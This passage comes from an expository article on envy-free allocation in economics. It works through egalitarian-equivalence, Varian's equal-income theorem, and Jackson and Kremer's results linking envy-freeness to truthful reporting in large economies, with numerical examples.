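Agent 1 avoids envy as long as m_1 is at least about 79% of m_2, and the same holds for agent 2 with the budgets reversed. Equal incomes are therefore sufficient but not necessary to avoid envy in a small group, but in a large group with sufficiently varied tastes, almost no other division of income avoids it.

With unequal incomes, however, agents are no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as under equal division. If agent 1's budget is five-sixths of agent 2's, agent 1 buys about (7.5, 3.53), which they value at 5.83. They do not envy agent 2, whose bundle they value at 5.56, but they value an equal share at 6.

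An envy-free starting point does not guarantee an envy-free result either. Suppose agent 1 starts with (9, 1.5) and agent 2 with (3, 10.5). Neither envies the other. The price of x settles at 0.9 units of y, so agent 1's bundle is worth 9.6 and agent 2's is worth 13.2. Trade raises agent 1's utility from 4.95 to 5.45, but agent 1 now envies agent 2, whose new bundle would give agent 1 a utility of 5.95.

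### What holds at every efficient allocation

Even when a fixed stock is divided unequally, an efficient allocation leaves at least one person who envies nobody, as we saw, and at least one whom nobody envies. If everyone were envied by someone, there would again be a loop of envious people who could all gain if each took the bundle of the next.

This result requires that people can exchange whole bundles, which is why it fails for Ines and Jon. It does not require convex tastes or equal incomes. The person with the red paint envies nobody, and nobody envies the person with the blue paint.

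In 1976 Varian used the result to define what it means to help the worst-off without comparing utilities between people. In his definition, a worst-off person is someone nobody envies, and the aim is to minimise the number of people that person envies.

In 1975 Terrence Daniel proposed *balanced envy*, a condition for economies with production that requires each person to envy as many people as envy them. Ines and Jon meet this condition if she gets 7.5 loaves and he gets 2.5. With a fixed stock of goods, an efficient allocation has no loops of envy, so envy can balance only if no one envies anyone.

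### Egalitarian-equivalence

The main alternative to envy-freeness also comes from Pazner and Schmeidler, who published it in 1978. An allocation is *egalitarian-equivalent* if everyone is indifferent between their own bundle and the same reference bundle, z_0. There need not be enough goods to give everyone z_0. In the first example, both agents are indifferent between their market bundles and (6.35, 6.35), although two such bundles would take 12.7 units of each good.

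This criterion works in many cases where envy-freeness fails. Efficient, egalitarian-equivalent allocations exist whenever people always want more of each good, even if their tastes are not convex. They also exist quite generally when there is production. One such allocation gives Ines seven loaves and Jon three loaves and the day off. Each is indifferent between their own bundle and a full day's work with seven loaves. Every split that gives Ines between seven and eight loaves is egalitarian-equivalent, and the more bread she gets, the more leisure the reference bundle contains.

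Biswas objects that people might never choose the reference bundle. Two workers might both prefer to work less than it requires, and it is then unclear why equality in a situation neither wants should justify the one they are in. Thomson is less troubled by hypothetical bundles, since other theories of fair choice also judge outcomes by comparing them with imaginary situations.

A more serious failing is that one person can get more than another in a way that is hard to defend. Suppose three people share 11 apples and 11 pears, and an apple is worth 1.75 pears to Kim, 2 to Lev and 4 to Mia. The following allocation is efficient:

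- Kim gets 11 pears.
- Lev gets six apples.
- Mia gets five apples.

All three are indifferent between their own bundle and four apples with four pears, so the allocation is egalitarian-equivalent. But Mia envies Lev. Although she likes apples more than anyone, she gets only five, which are enough to match the reference bundle for her, while Lev needs six and gets them. With equal incomes and a price of two pears per apple, Kim would still get 11 pears, but Lev and Mia would get 5.5 apples each, and nobody would envy anyone.

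In extreme cases, an egalitarian-equivalent allocation can give one person everything. Suppose agent 1 cares only about the total number of pieces of fruit and agent 2 gets no benefit from apples without pears. If there are 12 of each and the reference bundle is 24 apples, agent 1 is indifferent between all the fruit and the reference bundle, and agent 2 is indifferent between the reference bundle and nothing. Giving all the fruit to agent 1 is therefore efficient and egalitarian-equivalent. A better choice of reference bundle can prevent this, but Thomson reports that in some economies every efficient, egalitarian-equivalent allocation gives one person at least as much of every good as another, and more of at least one.

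The two criteria agree more often in small groups. With two people, every envy-free allocation is egalitarian-equivalent, as the first example illustrates. *Compatibility of egalitarian equivalence and envy-freeness in a continuum-agent economy* shows that when tastes vary continuously from person to person, an efficient allocation can meet both criteria only in a special case that a slight change in the economy would rule out. If everyone in such an economy has a Cobb–Douglas utility function, the kind used in the first example, an efficient allocation can meet both only if everyone has the same tastes.

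## Why only equal incomes remain in a large exchange economy

In the economy with 12 units of each good, either agent could have up to 26% more money than the other without causing envy. This margin shrinks as people with intermediate tastes join, and it disappears in a continuum economy where tastes vary smoothly from person to person. Every efficient, envy-free allocation in that economy is an equal-income market allocation. Bundles are again certain, so "envy-free" means ex post envy-free.

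### Varian's theorem

Varian (1976), in *Two problems in the theory of fairness*, proved the first result of this kind. Each agent is labeled by a number t between 0 and 1 and gets utility u(t, z) from a bundle z. The utility function is continuous, so people with nearby values of t have similar tastes, and strictly concave in z, so people like balanced bundles. An efficient, envy-free allocation is an equal-income market allocation if the bundle z(t) that agent t receives is a differentiable function of t.

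The proof takes three steps:

1. Agent t would get u(t, z(s)) from agent s's bundle. If t envies nobody, this is largest at s = t, so its derivative with respect to s is zero there: ∇u(t, z(t)) · z′(t) = 0. Here ∇u lists agent t's marginal utilities, one for each good, and z′(t) lists how fast the amount of each good changes from one agent to the next.
2. At an efficient allocation in which everyone holds some of every good, all agents would exchange small amounts of any two goods at the same rate, since otherwise two of them could gain by trading. So there is a single list of prices, p, such that ∇u(t, z(t)) = λ(t)p for every agent, where λ(t) is a positive number.
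3. Substituting this into the first equation and dividing by λ(t) gives p · z′(t) = 0. The value of the bundle, p · z(t), is therefore the same for everyone.

Because utility is concave, a person whose own exchange rates match the prices has the best bundle their money can buy. So everyone has the same budget and buys their favourite affordable bundle.

In a large economy, varied tastes no longer protect an unequal division from envy. Suppose that budgets rise steadily with the taste parameter t. A neighbour whose t is higher than yours by a small amount δ has more money than you, by an amount proportional to δ. The neighbour's mix of goods is slightly wrong for you, but the resulting loss is proportional to δ², because small departures from a best choice do very little harm. If δ is small enough, the gain from the extra money exceeds this loss, and you envy your neighbour.

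### How the margin shrinks in a finite group

A finite example shows how quickly this happens. Agent a has the utility function u_a = a ln x + (1 − a) ln y, where a is the share of the budget that the agent spends on x. If the allocation is efficient, everyone faces the same prices, but their budgets m_a may differ. Agent a buys a·m_a/p_x units of x and (1 − a)·m_a/p_y units of y. Agent b's bundle would change agent a's utility by

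u_a(z_b) − u_a(z_a) = ln(m_b/m_a) − KL(a‖b),

where

KL(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

KL(a‖b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares is from another. It is zero if a = b and positive otherwise. Agent a therefore envies agent b exactly when ln(m_b/m_a) exceeds KL(a‖b). Prices and the total amount of goods cancel out, so these limits on inequality are the same whether goods per head stay fixed or become scarcer.

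Equivalently, b's bundle is worth as much to a as a budget of m_b × e^(−KL(a‖b)). If two agents have tastes 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.4 ln(7/3) ≈ 0.339 in either direction. Since e^0.339 ≈ 1.40, one of them can have about 40% more money before the other becomes envious.

Now add agents with tastes 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the agent with taste 0.3 has a budget of 100 and we want the agent with taste 0.7 to have as much as possible, the budgets are as follows:

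| Taste | Largest budget without envy | Budget that would be worth as much to the agent with taste 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 102.2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 104.3 | 96.0 |
| 0.6 | 106.4 | 88.5 |
| 0.7 | 108.8 | 77.6 |

The agent with taste 0.3 would still not envy an agent with taste 0.7 who had an income of 140. But the agent with taste 0.4 can have only 102.2, and each of the others is limited by the agent with the next lower taste. The incomes of the agents with tastes 0.3 and 0.7 can now differ by at most about 9%.

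Only the no-envy constraints between people with neighbouring tastes bind, because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between tastes. KL(0.3‖0.5) is about 0.082, while KL(0.3‖0.4) and KL(0.4‖0.5) add up to only 0.042. So if no one envies the next person up, no one envies anyone further away.

The same fact explains how fast the gap shrinks. With n evenly spaced tastes there are n − 1 steps. Each step in taste is proportional to 1/(n − 1), so each step in log income is proportional to 1/(n − 1)², and the total gap in log income is proportional to 1/(n − 1). For tastes between 0.3 and 0.7, the largest possible ratio between the end budgets is exactly 1.403^(1/(n−1)), where 1.403 is the ratio for two people.

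| Number of tastes | Distance between neighbours | Average step in budget | Largest gap from end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| 11 | 0.04 | 0.34% | 3.4% |
| 41 | 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.85% |
| 101 | 0.004 | 0.003% | 0.34% |

If people's tastes are drawn at random from the range, some neighbours are further apart and the gap is about twice as large on average, but it still shrinks like 1/n.

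The income gap that can exist without envy shrinks more slowly as the population grows if there are more goods. With three goods, a taste consists of two numbers, so neighboring tastes among n people are about 1/√n apart and the gap shrinks like 1/√n. With ten goods it shrinks like n^(−1/9), so making the population a thousand times larger reduces the gap by only a little more than half. A town with many goods and very varied tastes may therefore have noticeably unequal budgets without envy, even though a continuum of people could not.

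### Proofs that assume less

Varian's theorem assumes that bundles change smoothly from one person to the next, which is a condition on the allocation itself. A stronger theorem would rely only on facts about the economy, such as people's tastes. In the example this is easy. If neither a nor b envies the other, then

−KL(b‖a) ≤ ln(m_b/m_a) ≤ KL(a‖b).

Both bounds shrink like (b − a)² as b approaches a. Dividing by b − a shows that the rate at which budgets change with taste is zero everywhere, so all budgets are equal. This argument does not assume that budgets change smoothly.

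Several economists looked for more general versions. Thomson reports that Norman Kleinberg and Andrew McLennan examined in 1980 how far Varian's conditions are necessary. Kleinberg's *Fair allocations and equal incomes* (1980) uses pointwise Lipschitz conditions, which limit how fast a quantity can change near any point. Kleinberg, and then Paul Champsaur and Guy Laroque in 1981, also replaced the assumption about the allocation with assumptions about the economy. These require preferences to be smooth, strictly monotonic and strictly convex, and to depend continuously on a list of parameters ranging over an open set. Since an open set has no isolated points, for every person there are others with almost the same tastes. Andreu Mas-Colell gave other conditions on the economy in 1987.

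Hammond's *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (2004) simplifies Champsaur and Laroque's result. The proof starts from the prices that support an efficient allocation and each person's budget at those prices. Budgets must vary continuously with taste. If people with tastes closer and closer to yours all had budgets well above yours, you would envy them, and if their budgets were well below yours, they would envy you. Hammond then follows a smooth path from one taste to another and shows, as in the example, that the absence of envy in both directions forces the budget's rate of change to be zero. If such a path connects every pair of tastes, everyone has the same budget.

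Hammond's result tests for envy over net trades, meaning what people gain and give up in exchange, instead of final bundles. The only efficient allocation without envy is then the one that ordinary trade reaches from people's original property, with no redistribution. The two versions agree if everyone starts with an equal share. Mas-Colell had studied envy over net trades in *Exchange economies with many traders* (1985), a chapter on which properties single out market allocations among all efficient ones in a continuum of traders. The chapter also considers the core and a condition under which each trader receives exactly the gains from trade that they contribute.

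### Where unequal budgets survive

Donnini and Pesce (2021) point out in *Fairness and Formation Rules of Coalitions* that Varian's approach needs a continuum of tastes, and that a continuum of agents is not enough. Suppose an economy has 1,000 people with taste 0.3 and 1,000 with taste 0.7. People with the same taste must have equal budgets, but one group's budgets can still be 40% larger than the other's, just as when there was one person of each taste. Adding more copies of these people doesn't change this. Thomson notes that replicating an economy is one of the most convenient ways to model its growth, and that envy-freeness behaves differently from the core under replication. Under standard assumptions, the core shrinks towards the market allocations as the number of copies grows, while the set of efficient, envy-free allocations need not shrink.

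A gap in an otherwise dense range of tastes also allows unequal budgets. In Hammond's example, the scholarly mainly want books and the prodigal prefer showy consumption. The prodigal can have larger budgets without making the scholarly envious, because a scholar would not want a bundle with so few books. In the numerical example, if people's tastes fill the ranges from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.7, budgets must be equal within each range. But since KL(0.4‖0.6) is about 0.081, everyone in one range can have a budget up to 8.4% larger than everyone in the other.

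Such gaps matter in practice when a need is very specific. Someone who receives dialysis may have a much costlier bundle than a healthy person with the same income, yet few healthy people would want to swap. They probably would if they could spend the extra money on anything.

The theorem can also fail in large finite groups when some people would not benefit from a larger budget. *Large vs. Continuum Assignment Economies* (Pycia and Miralles, 2017) studies lotteries over indivisible objects when people cannot pay one another. In a continuum, the efficient lotteries that are envy-free ex ante match those that people would buy with equal budgets. In large finite groups, some efficient, envy-free lotteries are not close to any that people would buy with almost equal budgets. This happens because someone who is sure to get their favourite object cannot gain from a slightly different lottery.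 A larger budget would not change their choice, so we can infer little about their budget from their lack of envy.

### Comparing yourself with a group

Zhou (1992), in *Strictly fair allocations in large exchange economies*, used a stricter test to show that only equal incomes remain, without assuming varied tastes. An allocation is *strictly envy-free* if nobody prefers the average bundle of any group of other people to their own. Zhou proved that if utility functions are differentiable, the efficient allocations in a large economy that pass this test are exactly the equal-income market allocations. He proved this both for a sequence of growing economies and for an economy with a continuum of people.

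To see how the stronger test works in the replica economy, suppose both goods have a price of 1, people with taste 0.3 have a budget of 100, and people with taste 0.7 have 120. Those with taste 0.3 buy (30, 70) and those with taste 0.7 buy (84, 36). Nobody with taste 0.3 envies anyone with taste 0.7, because to them the bundle (84, 36) is worth only as much as a budget of 85.5. But a group of nine people with taste 0.3 and one with taste 0.7 has an average bundle of (35.4, 66.6), which is worth as much to someone with taste 0.3 as a budget of 101.5. Everyone else with that taste therefore envies the group.

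The same construction works whenever budgets differ. Let a small fraction ε of a group be richer people with bundle z_s, while the rest hold the same bundle as you, z_t. The group's average bundle is z_t + ε(z_s − z_t). For small ε, swapping your bundle for this average changes your utility by about ε∇u · (z_s − z_t), which equals ελ times the difference in budgets because ∇u = λp. This change is positive because the others are richer, however different their tastes are from yours. Their mix of goods may not suit you, but that hardly matters when the average is so close to your own bundle.

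This result depends on preferences being differentiable. Suppose someone always uses the two goods together in equal amounts and holds (50, 50). Replacing a tenth of this bundle with a tenth of the richer bundle (84, 36) gives (53.4, 48.6), which contains fewer complete pairs. This person would not envy the group, although its average bundle costs more.

Zhou's test allows comparisons with groups of any size and composition. Comparing each person only with the average of everyone is much less demanding. If half the people in the replica economy have each taste, the average bundle is (57, 53). Someone with taste 0.3 values that bundle as much as a budget of 99.8. Their own budget is 100, so they would not object.

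Donnini and Pesce found that testing only for envy of small groups gives the same result as testing for envy of all groups, no matter how small the size limit, but testing only for envy of large groups can let more allocations pass. In the example, someone with taste 0.3 can envy a group of up to about 97% of the population, so the unequal budgets would pass if the test covered only groups larger than 98%. Donnini and Pesce also found that a person envies groups of every size exactly when that person would rather have kept their initial endowment.

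In this argument, envying a group means wanting to join it and receive its average bundle. This is harder to defend as a complaint than ordinary envy, because there may be nobody in the group who has that bundle. A person with taste 0.3 in the replica economy who is told that nobody has the bundle (35.4, 66.6) might reasonably answer that the other group still has more money. But that is an objection to unequal budgets in themselves, and the original test was meant to avoid assuming that unequal budgets are objectionable.

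Zhou also considered economies in which a few large traders deal with a continuum of small ones. Donnini and Pesce report that in an efficient, strictly envy-free allocation, all the small traders have the same income and no large trader has less. A large trader can have more because a group that includes one can dilute that trader's bundle only to a limited extent.

### Larger budgets for need or merit

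Under standard conditions, almost any efficient allocation can result from some set of prices and budgets if someone can redistribute money first. A planner who wants an efficient allocation can therefore treat the problem as choosing budgets. If tastes are dense enough, any choice except equal budgets causes envy.

For example, *Competitive Equilibria with Unequal Budgets* (2021) considers two people who share a divisible resource. The whole resource is worth 1 to the first person and 99 to the second. John Rawls argued that society should do as much as it can for its worst-off members. Applied to these utilities, his principle gives the first person 99% of the resource, so that each gets a utility of 0.99. The first person then needs a budget 99 times as large as the second's, and the second envies the first. Equal budgets would remove the envy, but the first person would get a utility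 of 0.5 and the second 49.5. Even the smallest inequality in budgets causes envy here, because differences in taste cannot prevent it when there is only one good.

With more goods, small inequalities may cause no envy in a small group, but even modest rewards cause envy in a larger one. Suppose 41 people have tastes evenly spaced from 0.3 to 0.7, and the person in the middle has a larger budget. If it is 1% larger, 14 people envy her, and if it is 10% larger, all 40 others do. The same people envy her whether she gets the extra money because she is ill or because she has worked harder.

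A planner who maximises a weighted sum of these utilities gives people budgets in proportion to their weights. If one person has 10% more weight than the others, the planner's best allocation is efficient, but everyone else envies her. Lowering her weight until the envy disappears would leave her with the same budget as the others, or at most a tiny fraction more.

Some people think this counts against the test. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues argue that the test ignores merit, and that dividing goods only to avoid envy could weaken motivation and encourage people to rely on others' efforts. Others could read the theorem as an argument for equal incomes, since these follow from two conditions that do not mention income. Which reading is better depends on whether everyone has an equal claim to the goods.

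One compromise is to compare only people who share a publicly visible characteristic. Hammond's argument then requires equal budgets within each group but allows them to differ between groups, so a pension can depend on date of birth. A 30-year-old may still prefer a pensioner's bundle, but that preference no longer violates the test.

Even if envy did not matter, however, the planner could not give people larger budgets because of their tastes unless those tastes were visible, since people could gain by pretending to have the tastes that bring more money. Mas-Colell and Vives (1993) note in *Implementation in Economies with a Continuum of Agents* that, for an allocation to be workable in an economy with a continuum of people, nobody can prefer the net trade of someone they could pretend to be.

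## Why private information rules out envy when there are many agents

When tastes are private and the group is large, a planner is much less free to reject envy-freeness. Any workable rule must then give people prospects that they would not trade for those of anyone the planner cannot tell apart from them.

In a small group, a strategy-proof rule can still leave envy. Suppose two identical tickets are for sale. Ada values one ticket at 10 and a second one at 9. Bo values one at 12 and has no use for another. Each gets a ticket and pays the value the other loses because of their presence. Without Bo, Ada would have a second ticket worth 9 to her, so Bo pays 9. Without Ada, Bo would be no better off, so Ada pays nothing. This payment rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, is strategy-proof, but Bo envies Ada, who got the same ticket for free. Bo can't get a free ticket by copying Ada's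 report, because if both report 10 and 9, each gets a ticket and pays 9.

Suppose there are two people like Ada, two like Bo, and four tickets. If any one of them stayed away, the spare ticket would go to someone like Ada, who values a second ticket at 9. So everyone pays 9, and nobody envies anyone else.

Jackson and Kremer proved in *Envy-Freeness and Implementation in Large Economies* (2003; journal version 2007) that the kind of envy Bo felt generally cannot arise in large groups.

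### The model

Besides a private type, each person has a *label*, which is everything about them that the planner can observe and act on, such as age or property. A common *state*, s, can affect both people's tastes and how many people have each type. There are finitely many labels, types and states. Given the state and the labels, types are drawn independently, and the share of people with each label converges as the number of people, n, grows.

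An allocation has a public part, such as a bridge that everyone uses, and a private part for each person. A person's utility depends on both parts, the person's label and type, and the state. Utility is bounded, and small changes in the allocation change it only slightly.

The planner's goal is a *social choice function*, which picks an allocation for every state and every list of types. It must treat people with the same label and type alike. Jackson and Kremer consider a sequence of these functions, one for each n. As n grows, the public part of the allocation converges to some f_0(s), and the private part for a person with label ℓ and type t converges to some f_1(s, ℓ, t).

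For example, a planner divides irrigation water among farmers who privately know whether their crops are thirsty or hardy. Three-quarters of the farmers grow thirsty crops in one state of the world, and a quarter do in the other. The planner wants to give farmers with thirsty crops a large share of water and the others a small share.

The planner knows neither the state nor the types, so a mechanism can use only labels and reports. Jackson and Kremer call a mechanism *robustly incentive compatible* if telling the truth is a best choice on average when the others are truthful, even for someone who has learned the state. The planner's goal is *robustly approximately implementable* if there are such mechanisms, one for each n, whose allocations come arbitrarily close to the goal with probability approaching one as n grows.

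### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that a convergent goal is robustly approximately implementable only if its limit meets two conditions:

1. Nobody prefers the limit bundle of another type with the same label. For every state s, label ℓ and pair of types t and t′,

   u(f_0(s), f_1(s, ℓ, t); s, ℓ, t) ≥ u(f_0(s), f_1(s, ℓ, t′); s, ℓ, t).

2. The limit depends on the state only through the proportions of types, because reports reveal nothing else about it.

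The envy condition follows from the requirement that a person of type t cannot expect to do better by reporting t′. Given the state, one person's type carries no information about the others' types, so the others' reports look the same on average whether that person has type t′ or only claims it. In a large group, someone who falsely reports t′ therefore gets almost exactly what a real person of type t′ gets. Both people's bundles approach f_1(s, ℓ, t′), and the public part approaches f_0(s). If a person of type t preferred that outcome to their own, they would gain by lying once n was large enough.

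In the irrigation example, suppose a farmer with hardy crops values the large share at 10 more than the small one. In the limit this farmer envies those with thirsty crops, so no robust mechanism can deliver the plan. The planner could remove the envy by charging 12 extra for the large share, provided that farmers with thirsty crops value the difference at more than 12.

The theorem doesn't have to assume that one report has little influence, because convergence already implies it. If the first person on the list could decide whether to build the bridge, the public part would depend on that person's type however large n was, so it would not converge to something determined by the state alone. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, show that influence is greatest when players' signals are identically distributed and a simple majority decides.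 Even then, if every vote is equally likely to go either way, one person's chance of deciding the result is about 8% among 101 voters and 0.8% among 10,001.

### Which kind of envy disappears

The theorem concerns interim envy, which is envy when people know their own type, and possibly the state, but not the result of any lottery. The bundle attached to a type may be a lottery, so losers may still envy winners of the same type afterwards. But if the limit bundles involve no lottery, realised bundles come close to them, so large groups have almost no ex post envy among people with the same label.

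The condition also rules out little when goods per person shrink as the group grows. If a single prize goes to whoever reports the highest value, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. The condition still holds, because each person's chance of winning tends to zero and so everyone's limit bundle is nothing. The goal even counts as approximately implementable, since withholding the prize would barely change anyone's prospects. The theorem therefore matters most when goods per person stay fixed.

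Envy can also remain when people cannot pretend to be those they envy. Suppose a large town has equal numbers of people like Ines, who can bake ten loaves a day, and people like Jon, who can bake two. The planner sees how much each person bakes, but not their skill or their hours, and asks Ines to bake ten loaves and Jon none. Ines can pass for Jon by baking nothing and taking the day off, which she values at six loaves. To prevent this, the planner must give her at least eight of every ten loaves, leaving Jon at most two. Jon cannot pass for Ines, because he cannot bake ten loaves. If she gets eight loaves and he gets two, nobody gains by lying, but Jon would still rather have her bread and her working day than his own two loaves and day off.

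### Why equal treatment matters

Without a requirement of equal treatment, the planner could give everything to the first person on the list. Nobody's report would matter, so nobody would have a reason to lie, but everyone else would envy that person. Jackson and Kremer exclude such rules by definition.

They do allow different treatment for people with different labels, such as buyers and sellers, so how much envy the theorem rules out depends on what the planner may observe and use. If the planner could observe and use every relevant taste, each group with the same label would contain only one type, and the condition would impose no restriction.

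### Bets on other people's types

Robustness excludes a method that Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed in the 1980s, which uses people's beliefs to separate them. In the irrigation example, suppose both states are equally likely beforehand. Farmers with thirsty crops then think there is a 75% chance that thirsty crops are common, and farmers with hardy crops think there is a 25% chance. The planner attaches a bet to each report:

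- Anyone who reports thirsty crops receives 6 if most farmers report thirsty crops, and pays 18 otherwise.
- Anyone who reports hardy crops receives 6 if most farmers report hardy crops, and pays 18 otherwise.

Truthful farmers break even on average, because 0.75 × 6 = 0.25 × 18. A farmer with hardy crops who claimed to have thirsty ones would expect to lose 12 on the bet, more than the 10 that the extra water is worth. Farmers with thirsty crops can therefore get the large share without paying extra on average. The bets also balance in a large group, since three-quarters of the farmers receive 6 and a quarter pay 18.

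The scheme breaks down if farmers learn the state. A farmer with hardy crops who hears that thirsty crops are common loses 18 by telling the truth and gains 16 by lying, counting the extra water. Raising this farmer's estimate of the chance that thirsty crops are common from 25% to 30% is enough to make lying the better choice. Scaling up both bets equally would allow for more error in the estimate, but it could never deter a farmer with hardy crops who thinks the two states equally likely.

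Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, object that such schemes need a publicly known, one-to-one link between what people want and what they believe. That link can fail, for example, when two farmers with the same crops have read different forecasts. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, accepts that the schemes are available in most versions of such models, but calls them "highly nonrobust". Someone who trusts the planner's estimate of everyone's beliefs could still reject the robustness condition, and therefore the theorem.

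### Private tastes and private facts

McLean and Postlewaite's *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (2002) seems to contradict the theorem. It shows that the conflict between efficiency and truthful reporting becomes arbitrarily small if each person is *informationally small*, meaning that their information is very unlikely to change the best estimate of the state by much, given what the others know. The result covers a large class of allocations but does not require them to be envy-free.

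An example in their 1999 working paper shows how this works. Three sellers each own one unit of a good, and three buyers have money. In the good state, a unit is worth 23 to a buyer and 20 to a seller, and in the bad state it is worth 7 and 4. Each seller gets a private signal about the state. If the price depended on a seller's own word, every seller would report good news. Instead, the planner takes the majority's report as the state and pays each seller as follows:

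| Seller's own report | Majority reports good | Majority reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 22 | 5 |
| Bad | 21 | 6 |

A seller who disagrees with the majority loses 1. Lying could raise the price only if the other two sellers disagreed with each other, which is unlikely when signals are accurate. If each signal is right 99% of the time, a seller with bad news expects 6.15 from telling the truth and 5.50 from lying. Telling the truth is the better choice as long as each signal is right more than about 97% of the time.

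Each seller's private information is about the good, and the other sellers' reports reveal it almost as well as that seller's own report would. A planner who knows the state also knows everyone's tastes. McLean and Postlewaite say they leave out any private component of people's values. Jackson and Kremer let people have private information about their own tastes, which nobody else's report can replace. A farmer can then pass for someone with different crops, which rules out envy.

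### From no envy back to a mechanism

Jackson and Kremer also proved a converse. It applies if the planner can exclude people from every good, and if each person's tastes depend only on their own label and type. If the limit is envy-free and depends on the state only through the proportions of types, a simple mechanism can approximate it:

1. Everyone reports a type.
2. The planner picks about √n people at random and gives them a fixed bundle, whatever they reported.
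3. The planner uses the reports of these √n people to estimate the state.
4. Everyone else gets the limit bundle for the estimated state and their own label and report.

The sampled people cannot affect their own bundles, so they have no reason to lie. The others cannot affect the estimate, so each faces a fixed menu with one bundle for each type. Since the limit is envy-free in every state, the bundle for each person's true type is the best on the menu for that person, even if the estimate is wrong.

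With 10,000 farmers, the planner samples 100, or 1% of them, and mistakes one state for the other less than once in a million times. With 100 farmers, the planner samples ten and makes this mistake about 5% of the time.

The bundles may not add up exactly to the stock, so the planner has to hold back a little water. When thirsty crops are common, the number of farmers out of 10,000 who grow them typically differs from 7,500 by about 43. Hashimoto (2013), in *The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets*, describes a mechanism that never exceeds the stock and in which truth-telling is always best. In large markets, it can approximate any incentive compatible rule for the corresponding continuum, including efficient, envy-free ones. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, have since built a finite mechanism for people who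 need several indivisible goods at once.

The 2003 version of Jackson and Kremer's paper did not limit the converse to tastes that depend only on a person's own label and type. The revision added this condition and two examples meant to show that the converse can fail without it.

In one of these examples, people choose between alternatives a and b. In one state, type 1 prefers a and type 2 prefers b, and in the other state their tastes are reversed. Giving everyone their favourite causes no envy, but any list of reports could have come from either state. If the reports happen to suggest the wrong state, someone who knows the true state gains by lying. This argument assumes that truth-telling must be best whatever the others report, but Jackson and Kremer's formal definition requires it to be best only on average in each state. The sampling mechanism meets that requirement here because a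 large sample almost always identifies the state.

The other example involves a project that nobody can avoid. Three-quarters of a town support it in one state and a quarter in the other, and the planner wants to build it only when supporters are the minority. Everybody gets the same result, so nobody envies anyone else. But if truth-telling is best whatever the others report, an extra report of support can never make building less likely. The planner's goal cannot be met, because it requires the chance of building to fall as support rises.

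The formal definition again leaves a loophole, but only for contrived rules. For example, the planner could build if reported support is between an eighth and a half, or above seven-eighths. Whether true support is a quarter or three-quarters, a single report is much more likely to tip the decision at an eighth or seven-eighths, where honesty helps, than at a half, where it hurts.

### Choosing from a common menu

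The fixed menu has an exact counterpart in a continuum economy. Hammond proved in *Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies* (1979) that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it gives each person their favourite bundle from a menu that does not depend on their own type. The menu can depend on visible characteristics and on the distribution of types in the population. With such a menu, a false report cannot get anyone a bundle they like better. Conversely, if a mechanism is strategy-proof, the bundles a person could get by reporting each possible type form such a menu.

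The menu need not resemble a market budget with fixed prices. Hammond compares the result with Roger Guesnerie's *taxation principle*, under which a tax system is strategy-proof exactly when all people whom the government cannot tell apart face the same budget constraint after taxes and subsidies. That constraint may be curved, as it is when tax rates rise with income. If the planner also wants efficiency and tastes vary smoothly, the equal-income theorem implies that the only possible menu is the one equal budgets provide.

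Kolm valued envy-free allocations because people could have chosen them from a single menu. In a continuum of people with private tastes, people choose from a common menu under any mechanism that gives them no reason to lie about those tastes, whether or not the planner cares about equal freedom.

Azevedo and Budish (2011), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, reason in the opposite direction, from envy-freeness to honest reporting. A mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* if truth-telling becomes a best choice as the group grows, when the others' reports are drawn independently from any distribution that includes every type. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, which requires truth-telling to be a best choice in groups of every size, whatever the others report.

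They proved that a mechanism meets this condition if it treats everyone by the same rule and its lotteries cause no envy, whatever people report. The gain from copying someone else's report has two parts. The first comes from having that person's prospects instead of your own, and it cannot be positive if there is no envy. The second comes from changing the overall distribution of reports. Its upper limit shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√n as the population n grows, so multiplying the population by 100 makes the limit about ten times smaller. The result also holds if people envy only those who were luckier in a tie-breaking draw, but the limit then shrinks more slowly, at roughly n^(−1/4).

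In auctions of many identical items, envy gives bidders a reason to understate their values. Suppose the market-clearing price is 6. If winners pay their own bids, an honest bidder who values an item at 10 pays 10 and envies a winner who bid 7. Bidding 7 would have won the item for 7, even in a huge auction. If all winners pay 6, nobody envies anybody, and a single bidder has almost no influence on the price. According to Azevedo and Budish, studies of government securities auctions found that bidders understate their values considerably when they pay their own bids, but only negligibly when all pay the same price, even with as few as 13 bidders.

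They also point to evidence that real participants misreport under each mechanism they classify as open to manipulation in large groups. In 2013 the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania adopted a course-allocation system that is strategy-proof in the large but not strategy-proof. The school told its 1,600 students that they could not influence the clearing prices and should report their true preferences.

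### A public project that people can refuse

When people share a public good, ruling out envy can prevent them from getting it. Suppose a project costs 1 per person, and each person values it at either 0.5 or 3 with equal probability. The average value is 1.75, so a large group should almost certainly build it. Everyone enjoys the same project, so bundles differ only in what people pay, and anyone who paid more than another person would envy them. In the limit, everyone must therefore pay 1. People who value the project at 0.5 would lose 0.5, so they refuse if participation is voluntary.

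A pair of people can avoid this problem. They can build the project, which costs them 2 in total, unless both values are low. If both values are high, each pays 1. If only one is high, that person pays 1.5 and the other pays 0.5. A person with a high value gains 1.75 on average by telling the truth, but only 1.25 by claiming a low value. The false claim gains 2.5 if the other person's value is high and nothing if it is low, because the pair would not build. Someone with a low value never loses by taking part, and would lose by claiming a high value.

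Small groups have an advantage because one person's report can decide whether the project goes ahead. Let H be the probability that the project goes ahead when a given person reports a high value, and L the probability when that person reports a low one.

- People with low values will pay at most 0.5L on average.
- People with high values could claim a low value and gain at least 3L − 0.5L = 2.5L. They will therefore pay at most 3H − 2.5L on average.

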